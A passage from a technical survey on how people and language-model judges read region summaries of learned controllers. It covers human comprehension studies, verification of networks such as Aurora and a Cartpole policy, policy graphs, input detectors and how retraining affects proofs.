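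Accuracy depended much more on whether the specification was valid. People were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan, instead of considering every plan.

Participants were only very slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Those familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better overall, but their confidence was high and did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

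These results concern specifications of a robot's plans, not regions of a controller's inputs, and Siu and colleagues caution against applying them directly to real validation work. But the results do undermine the assumption that people understand a rule correctly because it is exact and short. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable, and found that none had tested this claim on people other than the authors.

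### Reading "only" as "always"

A reader can misjudge a region summary by picturing one sensible controller that fits it and overlooking the others. Suppose the car must brake whenever d is at most 0.2 and v is at least 0.5, and the summary says that it brakes only when d is below 0.6 and v is above 0.1. The required region lies inside the region in the summary, so a certifier might conclude that the controller meets the requirement. But a controller that never brakes would also fit this summary, and it would violate the requirement.

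Siu and colleagues did not test whether people confuse "only" with "always", and neither did Lage and colleagues. A direct test would show people one sentence, ask about particular states and allow the answer "cannot tell":

| Sentence shown | State | Does it brake, judging by the sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| It always brakes when d is at most 0.2 and v is at least 0.5 | d = 0.1, v = 0.7 | Yes |
| Same sentence | d = 0.3, v = 0.45 | Cannot tell |
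| It brakes only when d is below 0.6 and v is above 0.1 | d = 0.5, v = 0.3 | Cannot tell |
| Same sentence | d = 0.8, v = 0.7 | No |

Someone who reads "only" as "always" would answer "yes" in the third row, and someone who reads "always" as "only" would answer "no" in the second. The third answer option is essential because, with only "yes" and "no" available, a lucky guess would look the same as a correct reading.

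Indirect evidence suggests that training does not remove such errors. Siu and colleagues describe experiments by Vinter and others in which computer scientists trained in the specification language Z often relied on habits from everyday language. For example, they treated a rule as relevant to a case because the two shared words, even when the rule did not apply.

### Experiments with summaries of learned behaviour

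Several experiments have used summaries of learned or automated agents, but most did not test whether people read a region exactly. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) comes close to the first task, predicting an action. Participants saw a summary made up of examples of an agent's behaviour, then predicted its actions in other states. This tests how well people generalise from examples, whereas a region summary is supposed to state which inputs it covers.

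In *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021), participants read descriptions of six things an agent could do in a video game and chose a short summary for each from a list of eight. The 43 people who passed a control question chose accurately for four of the six. Choosing the right summary shows that a reader understood the general meaning of a description, but not that they noticed whether it says "always" or "only".

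*Why?* (2021) compared a visual tool called PolicyExplainer with written explanations of why an agent takes an action, why it doesn't take another one, and when it takes an action. Answers to the "when" questions give much the same information as a region summary. Some participants gave up on the written explanations for all three kinds of question because they found them too long and difficult. People who finished the first task took an average of 98 seconds with the text and 40 seconds with the visual tool, but those who finished the third averaged 56 seconds with either. The researchers recorded times and ratings of understandability in these tasks, neither of which shows whether people understood the answers correctly.

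People do not always prefer the summary they understand best, so preference ratings cannot replace comprehension tests. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), each participant used two kinds of summary of how several agents divide up their tasks. Participants answered more questions about coordination correctly with the new kind but showed only a limited preference for it. The researchers suggest that participants may have been more familiar with the flowchart style of the older kind. In the study by Siu and colleagues, participants preferred the text but did not read it more accurately.

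### Language models as judges

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues left a survey of people for future work and had six language models judge ORCAID's rules instead. Each judge received a description of the control task and the full text of two surrogates, labelled Model A and Model B. It scored both from 1 to 5 on 15 questions, justified each score, and then chose the better surrogate.

The rubric defines what scores of 1, 3 and 5 mean for each question. A surrogate scores 5 on region size if its regions have a clear physical meaning and are neither too large nor too small, and 1 if they are tiny, arbitrary clusters. It scores 5 on number of regions if it has no more than the task justifies. It scores 5 on stability if neighbouring regions generally give similar actions near their shared border, and 1 if the action jumps unpredictably.

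All six judges preferred ORCAID to the plain decision tree on seven of the nine tasks. On Pendulum, for example, ORCAID's average score was 4.0 and the tree's was 1.7. The judges split evenly on Hopper and Half Cheetah, where the tree had the higher average score. They preferred ORCAID to Cubist on every task except Hopper, where they again split evenly.

Several features of the design make these scores hard to interpret:

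- ORCAID was always Model A, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mention no run with the order reversed, so a preference for the first model could have raised its scores.
- At least four questions reward having few regions or parameters, so the average partly repeats the size comparison that it was meant to complement.
- The judges never saw the network. They could not tell whether a surrogate captured everything relevant to its decisions, although one question asks about this.
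- ORCAID's average for Half Cheetah was 2.6 beside the tree and 3.5 beside Cubist. If the judges saw the same rules both times, the score depends heavily on the competitor.

The judges' explanations also contain unsupported claims. One judge called the Pendulum tree "unverifiable", but each leaf of that tree is a box with a constant action, which a program can check directly.

The more basic problem is that the judges assessed whether the rules looked understandable. They did not have to use the rules to predict an action, so they gave no answers that could be marked right or wrong. A more capable model might predict every action correctly, but this would not show that a person could, because a language model can process hundreds of conditions at once. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may depend on the prompt and the choice of models, and that they have not yet established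 whether people would agree with the scores.

### Engineers who can ask questions

The participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment had to judge each specification without help. An engineer with a tool for testing hypotheses might do better, and Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) provide some evidence for this in *ASQ-IT*. Their system lets a user choose from menus to describe a situation, such as a car that starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. It then finds matching video clips in a library of recorded runs.

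The first test was whether laypeople could read and write such queries. After about ten minutes of training, forty people answered six multiple-choice questions with four options each. On four of the questions, about 90% answered correctly. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring a condition on what happens between the start and the end of the clip.

In the second experiment, 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning looked for a fault the researchers had planted. The simulated car drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car below it on the screen, and then it tried to hit other cars. Eight students could query the system, while five watched a fixed selection of clips. The students proposed possible triggers after seeing two videos, investigated with their tool, and gave a final answer. An exact answer earned 3 points.

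| Group | Average score before | Average score after | Exact final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive queries | 1.0 | 1.88 | 4 of 8 |
| Fixed clips | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 of 5 |

The students with queries improved, and most of them adjusted their confidence to fit what they had seen. But the groups are very small, and the scoring exaggerates the difference between them. Students initially scored 2 points if the exact trigger was among several guesses, but the final answer had to be a single guess, so nobody could keep a score of 2. Three of the five students with fixed clips started on 2, compared with one of the eight with queries. Because the study compared queries with video clips, it does not show whether queries are better than a written region summary.

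Users can also misunderstand what a query's results show. One student added an end position to a query to see whether the car could get there, and the experimenter had to explain that the system shows only clips in which it does. Similarly, an engineer who asks for clips that start near an obstacle and end with braking will see the car brake every time, even if it usually doesn't. To test whether the car always brakes near an obstacle, the engineer has to specify the start and leave the ending open, or search for clips without braking. Even if that search finds nothing, the car may fail to brake in situations outside the recorded runs.

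A verifier would close this gap, because it checks the whole region instead of a set of recorded runs. The students in Amitai and colleagues' experiment didn't have one, so the results don't show how much it would help.

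## What summaries have revealed and what they leave out

In a few documented cases, people have discovered by correctly reading a region summary that the controller, or the model behind it, was wrong. But a summary can hide a fault even when every sentence in it is true.

### Faults found by examining regions

In their work on dtControl 2.0, Ashok and colleagues found a bug in the cruise-control model by using an 11-node decision tree whose tests come from the equations of motion. A program called Uppaal Stratego computed the controller from a model of two cars, so the controller is not a neural network.

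The first test in that tree is whether the car can accelerate for one time step and still avoid a crash if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. Suppose both cars travel at 10 metres per second, and each can change its speed by 2 metres per second in a one-second step. The model's minimum speed is −6 metres per second, at which a car is reversing. If our car accelerates for one step and then brakes, the gap shrinks by 34 metres before both cars reach that minimum. If it coasts for one step and then brakes, the gap shrinks by 16 metres, and if it brakes immediately, the gap stays the same. At these speeds, the tree permits acceleration when the gap exceeds the required distance by more than 34 metres, and coasting when it exceeds it by more than 16. An engineer can check these figures by hand, but could hardly do the same for the 987-node tree with standard cuts.

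Ashok and colleagues credit the discovery to the tree's readability, but they mention the bug only briefly. Working out the tests from the equations may have helped as much as reading the finished tree.

The three-node tree that determinization produced would have been a misleading summary of the original controller. If the original controller never lets the car accelerate in a region, accelerating there would be unsafe, but the small tree may exclude acceleration only because determinization dropped the action.

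Yang and colleagues found faults in a learned network when they applied Reinfier to Aurora, the controller that sets a computer's sending rate. They checked four requirements:

| Network conditions | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Aurora must not keep the same rate forever | Proved |
| Excellent | Aurora must eventually raise its rate | Refuted |
| At least half the data lost | Aurora must lower its rate immediately | Refuted |
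| At least half the data lost, persistently | Aurora must eventually lower its rate | Refuted |

The last one is the property that an earlier verification had wrongly reported as proved because of an encoding mistake.

Reinfier then searched for the sending ratio at which the third requirement begins to hold. With latency close to its minimum, Aurora always lowers its rate if the sending ratios are between 50.11 and 100. A ratio of 50.11 means that about 98% of the data is lost, so the guarantee starts only at that level of loss. Aurora may often slow down at smaller losses too, since a single combination of ten sending ratios for which it doesn't is enough to break the guarantee.

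Another search tested whether Aurora always lowers its rate above a certain latency ratio, and gave a limit of 98.07. The ratio is 1 when latency is at its minimum. Yang and colleagues conclude that Aurora lowers its rate only when the latency ratio is very high, but the search did not test whether Aurora also lowers its rate below the limit. Their result for the sending ratio contradicts the conclusion, since Aurora lowers its rate there at latency ratios between 1 and 1.01.

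Region queries also exposed faults that test scores had not revealed. Yang and colleagues trained a Cartpole network with a standard method, and it got a perfect score of 500 in each of 100 test episodes. They checked a box of states in which the cart is near the left edge and moving right, while the pole leans far to the right and is falling quickly. The network should always push right there, because pushing left would tip the pole further, but the verifier found a case where it pushed left. A controller that keeps the pole upright may never enter this box during a test, so the perfect scores were not evidence of how the network would act there.

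As several earlier sections explained, a summary can be wrong because samples miss exceptions, a surrogate differs from its network, or rounding changes an action near a border. Even a summary without these errors has the omissions described below.

### Limits on one input at a time

The shortest summaries give limits for each input separately. For example, the braking controller never brakes when d is at least 0.6 or when v is at most 0.1. No range of distance or speed alone guarantees braking, because at every distance some speed is too low for it, and at every speed some distance is too great. The controller does always brake when d is below 0.45 and v is at least 0.55, a box that covers 60% of the braking region, but a reader given only the single-input limits might conclude that it has no reliable braking conditions.

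Summaries that describe one input at a time can completely hide a controller's behaviour. Suppose a controller acts if and only if exactly one of its two inputs is above 0.5. For any value of either input, it acts for half the values of the other, so one-input summaries suggest that neither input matters, even though the two together determine the action.

Aurora's real limits show the same problem, because its threshold for packet loss depends on latency. When latency is close to its minimum, the limit on the sending ratio is 50.11, which corresponds to a loss of about 98%. Yang and colleagues also raised the lower limits on all three of Aurora's statistics together, looking for the smallest change that would alter the verifier's answer. They found that Aurora always lowers its rate when the sending ratio is at least 2.87, the latency ratio is at least 1.40 and latency inflation, which measures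 how latency is changing, is at least 0.60. A sending ratio of 2.87 corresponds to a loss of only about 65%.

Ranking the inputs by importance raises a similar difficulty. Yang and colleagues changed one statistic at a time and measured the smallest change that altered the output by a set amount. Latency inflation needed the smallest change in all four states they tested. But latency inflation was 0 in all four, and a change of 0.1 in latency inflation is not obviously comparable with a change of 0.1 in the sending ratio. The ranking therefore applies to those states and units, and may not hold for Aurora as a whole.

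### Volume and visits

Most methods measure regions by volume, but the braking example showed that most visits can fall in a small corner of a box where the controller behaves differently than it does in the rest of the box.

The error can be bounded if there is a limit on how unevenly visits are spread within a box. Suppose exceptions fill a share e of the box, and no part of the box receives more than k times its proportional share of the visits. Exceptions then account for at most k·e of the visits. In the braking controller's box with d up to 0.5 and v from 0.5, e is 3%, so if k is 10, exceptions account for at most 30% of the visits. If k is above about 33, they could account for every visit.

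An engineer can run the controller to estimate how often its inputs fall in each region, but the estimate applies only to that controller in those conditions. For example, a car that brakes later reaches shorter distances at higher speeds, and heavier traffic also changes how often each region occurs.

Weighting by visits can also hide important faults. The faulty Cartpole box would have had almost no weight in a summary based on ordinary runs, but the fault would matter as soon as a gust of wind pushed the pole into that box. A summary that gives both volume and visits lets the reader see where the two differ.

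### The part that remains undecided

Interval propagation left seven of the braking controller's 16 squares undecided. If a summary lists only the two squares labeled "always", the reader cannot tell whether the controller takes another action in the rest or the method proved nothing there.

Faults may well lie in the part of the input space that a summary leaves undecided. A controller that has learned its task roughly right may still put the border between two actions in slightly the wrong place. Its errors are then next to that border, which is also where methods that split boxes leave some undecided.

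Suppose the car must brake whenever d is at most 0.5 and v is at least 0.6. The braking controller violates this requirement in a triangle with corners at about (0.467, 0.6), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.7). The triangle makes up 0.17% of the input square, so a summary could determine what the controller does in 99% of the square without covering the triangle. In the division into 16 squares, the triangle lies inside an undecided square.

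It would therefore help to print the size of each part (12.5% always, 43.75% never and 43.75% undecided) and the share of visits that fall in the undecided part. For a box known to be mixed, the summary can give an example of each action.

### What happens after the action

A region summary describes one decision at a time, but a safe outcome usually depends on many decisions in a row. Suppose that the car covers a distance of 0.1v in each time step, and that v drops by 0.1 in each step when the car brakes and otherwise stays the same. Starting from d = 0.3 and v = 0.46, the braking controller brakes for four steps, which lowers the speed to 0.06. It then stops braking, and the car keeps rolling until it hits the obstacle.

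The same thing happens from every starting state in which the car is moving. The controller brakes only when v is above 0.1, so braking can never reduce the speed to 0. Without braking, the speed doesn't change, so the car keeps moving until it hits the obstacle. The summary included this braking rule, but a reader had to combine it with the car's motion to see that a collision was inevitable.

Verifiers can do this kind of reasoning automatically. In bounded model checking, the verifier links several copies of the network so that each copy's action helps determine the next copy's input. It then searches for a bad sequence of up to k steps. If it finds none, the proof covers only those k steps. A ten-step search from d = 0.3, v = 0.46 would miss the collision.

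A proof by k-induction has no such time limit. It first shows that a property holds in the first k states of every run, and then that whenever the property holds in k consecutive states, it also holds in the next one. The argument that the car never stops is an example with k = 1. For other properties, the second step may fail with k = 1 because of a state that satisfies the property but can never occur. Increasing k often excludes that state but makes the query larger.

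These proofs depend on a model of what the action does. In the multi-step queries about Aurora, each history must continue the previous one, with the values shifted by one place. The sending ratio can otherwise take any value in the chosen range at every step, regardless of what Aurora has done. On a real network, sending more data can itself cause losses, so the verifier may have found sequences that no real network would produce. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Reinfier alone cannot handle random or unknown environments in multi-step properties.

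If the environment has a finite number of states and known probabilities, a program can trace the controller's behavior exactly. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, start from an initial state and look up the network's action there. They add every state that action can lead to, then repeat the process for each new state. The model checker Storm then computes, for example, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Applied to region summaries, this method would support statements such as "in every state the car can reach, it brakes when d is below 0.2", which need not hold in states that never occur.

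### Graphs of behaviour

A complete list of reachable states is usually too long to read. In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) therefore group similar states into "abstract states" and draw arrows between them, labeled with the probability of each move. A reader can use the resulting abstract policy graph to predict likely sequences of actions and look for loops in which the controller might get stuck.

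Their program first groups recorded states by the controller's action. It then splits the groups by yes-or-no features, such as "the obstacle is near", until no feature makes much difference to the expected reward. The importance of a feature in a group is

|q₀ − q₁|·√(p₀p₁),

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of states without and with the feature, and q₀ and q₁ are their average expected rewards. If the obstacle is near in 20% of a group's states, and the average rewards are 10 when it is near and 50 when it is not, the importance is 40 · √(0.2 · 0.8) = 16. The program always splits the group with the most important feature next.

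The graph treats the next group as depending only on the current one, which can badly distort predictions over many steps. Suppose half the recorded moves from a group lead to braking and the other half stay in the group. The graph predicts that about 0.1% of runs will still be there after ten steps. But the moves that stay might all come from one kind of state, from which the car never leaves the group and so never brakes. The graph does not show this. Topin and Veloso acknowledge the approximation and report that it works well in their tests.

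Saulières classifies these graphs as surrogates, along with CAPS, a 2022 method that adds natural-language descriptions to a graph of abstract states. Such descriptions make the groups easier to understand but do not remove the errors from grouping.

In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022), the graph describes a team of robots, and the user chooses the predicates that define the groups. One example has three robots with six predicates each, which allow 262,144 combinations, but the graph contains only 63 states and 577 transitions. Since this is still too much to read, the program shows the most probable path from the start to the goal, which has eight states. Even this path can be rare. If each of its seven transitions had a probability of 0.7, the team would follow the whole path in only about 8% of runs.

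Boggess and colleagues call their graph "sound" because each transition in it occurred at least once in the recorded runs. This is weaker than soundness in verification, because the graph may lack possible transitions that did not occur in those runs. Their answers to "When do the robots do this?" also include every group of states in which the robots did it at least once, so the robots may not always do it in those states.

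### Inputs that can occur

Exceptions that never occur in practice can make a summary needlessly long. In one test of Aurora, Yang and colleagues let the sending ratio fall to 0.95, and the verifier found that this could change the output by more than 0.3. They note that a ratio below 1 is unrealistic, because more data would arrive than was sent. An engineer can exclude this case by adding a lower limit of 1 to the query.

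Other unrealistic inputs are harder to exclude. Each of Aurora's past measurements may be possible on its own even if the whole sequence is not. For camera images, no simple set of limits separates pictures of roads from random pixels. Engineers can train a second model, called a detector, to recognise realistic inputs. The always-claim then becomes "the controller brakes for every input in this region that the detector accepts". A detector that rejected everything would make every always-claim true, and one that wrongly rejects a realistic input can hide an exception to the claim.

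Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) show in *Hard to Explain* that a detector can also make explanations much harder to compute. They study three questions about a single decision by a model with yes-or-no features. The first is how few features would have to change to alter the decision. The second is how few features are enough to guarantee it, whatever the values of the others. The inputs that match the current one on those features form an always-region. The third is how many inputs in a region lead to a different decision, which gives the exact share needed for a "usually" statement.

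| Question about a decision tree | Without a detector | With a neural network as detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest inputs to change | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Fewest inputs that guarantee the decision | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Number of different decisions in the region | Polynomial time | #P-complete |

Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones, and #P-complete problems involve counting solutions instead of finding one. So a readable tree that replaces a controller can lose much of its computational advantage if a neural network is used to decide which inputs are realistic.

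When the controller is itself a neural network, however, adding a detector does not move these questions into a harder complexity class, because the program can combine the two networks into one and treat the result as the same kind of problem. The analysis may still take more computation, since the combined network is larger. All these results describe the worst case, so a particular controller and detector may be much easier to analyse.

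### Two networks with the same braking region

A region summary describes what a controller does but not which calculations inside the network produce it. A second network shows the difference:

M(d, v) = ReLU(v) − ReLU(d) − ReLU(2d − 0.9) − 0.1

The second network also brakes when its output is above 0. For d up to 0.45, the third unit is off and M = v − d − 0.1. For larger d, M = v − 3d + 0.8. Its braking region therefore has the same borders as the original controller's. The two networks take the same action at every point of the input square, so the same region statements are true of both.

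The calculations inside the two networks differ. The original has a unit that switches on when the speed exceeds the distance, and this unit is on whenever the controller brakes. The second network has no such unit. It measures speed and distance separately, and its third unit switches on at a distance of 0.45, whatever the speed.

A common measure of an input's importance is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. At d = 0.3 and v = 0.9, a small change in distance affects the original network's output three times as much as an equal change in speed. In the second network, the two have equal effects. An engineer who saw only the braking region could not tell which of these descriptions was correct.

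Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, found the same kind of difference in trained networks. They computed an optimal policy for a task and trained several networks to imitate it, using the same data but different random starting weights. They then used a model checker to find networks that visited the same states and took the same actions there. Some of these networks still differed in which inputs most influenced their outputs.

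These networks chose identical actions only in the states they reached, whereas the two braking networks match on the whole input square. Gross and colleagues also found that a combination of such networks could be more robust than a single network when the environment changed. Voting would have made no difference if all the networks had chosen the same action for every possible input.

For the states and the network that a proof covers, certification arguably needs to consider only behaviour. If the requirement is that the car brakes in a certain region, and a verifier proves that it does, the two braking networks meet the requirement equally well. An explanation of their internal calculations would add nothing to that proof and might be wrong. This argument doesn't apply to undecided regions, inputs outside the proved range or later changes to the weights.

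For example, suppose an engineer halves the weight of the last unit in each braking network. Before the change, neither network brakes at d = 0.6, v = 0.82. After it, the original network brakes there and the second still does not. The engineer could not have predicted this difference from the region summary, which is the same for both networks.

Researchers can study a network's calculations after verifying its behaviour. Gross and Spieker collect the reachable states that are relevant to a safety property and measure which units tend to be active together in those states. They then look for the most strongly connected units and for groups that work together. This can suggest which parts of a network matter for safe decisions, but correlation does not show that a unit causes an action. To test that, researchers must change the unit and check whether the action changes.

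### Sensor errors and retraining

A summary describes the controller's response to measurements, but a requirement usually concerns the actual distance and speed. An engineer who knows the sensors' maximum error can allow for it by shrinking the always-regions. If each measurement can be wrong by up to 0.02, the braking controller's largest always-box shrinks to actual distances below 0.43 and actual speeds of at least 0.57. It then covers about 55% of the braking region instead of 60%.

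A margin does not help if the sensor misses the obstacle entirely. The car may then report a distance of 1 when the obstacle is at 0.1, and the controller will not brake. The region summary is still correct, because it describes how the controller responds to a reported distance of 1. A claim about the actual obstacle needs separate evidence that the sensor detects it.

Retraining creates a different problem, because a proof applies only to the weights the verifier checked. Yang and colleagues' training method, Reintrainer, addresses this by alternating between training and verification until the verifier has proved all the chosen properties. When the controller takes a forbidden action, the penalty depends on how far the state is inside the region where that action is forbidden. Their Cartpole network passed the check that the ordinary network had failed and still scored 500 in every test,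 though training took 192 seconds instead of 60.

These final proofs cover the chosen properties. Retraining the network to correct the action in one box can move a border elsewhere, so the engineer has to recompute the rest of the summary. Comparing the old and new lists of boxes does not reliably reveal changes, because a different search can produce different boxes for the same controller. A verifier can instead search both networks together for an input on which their actions differ.
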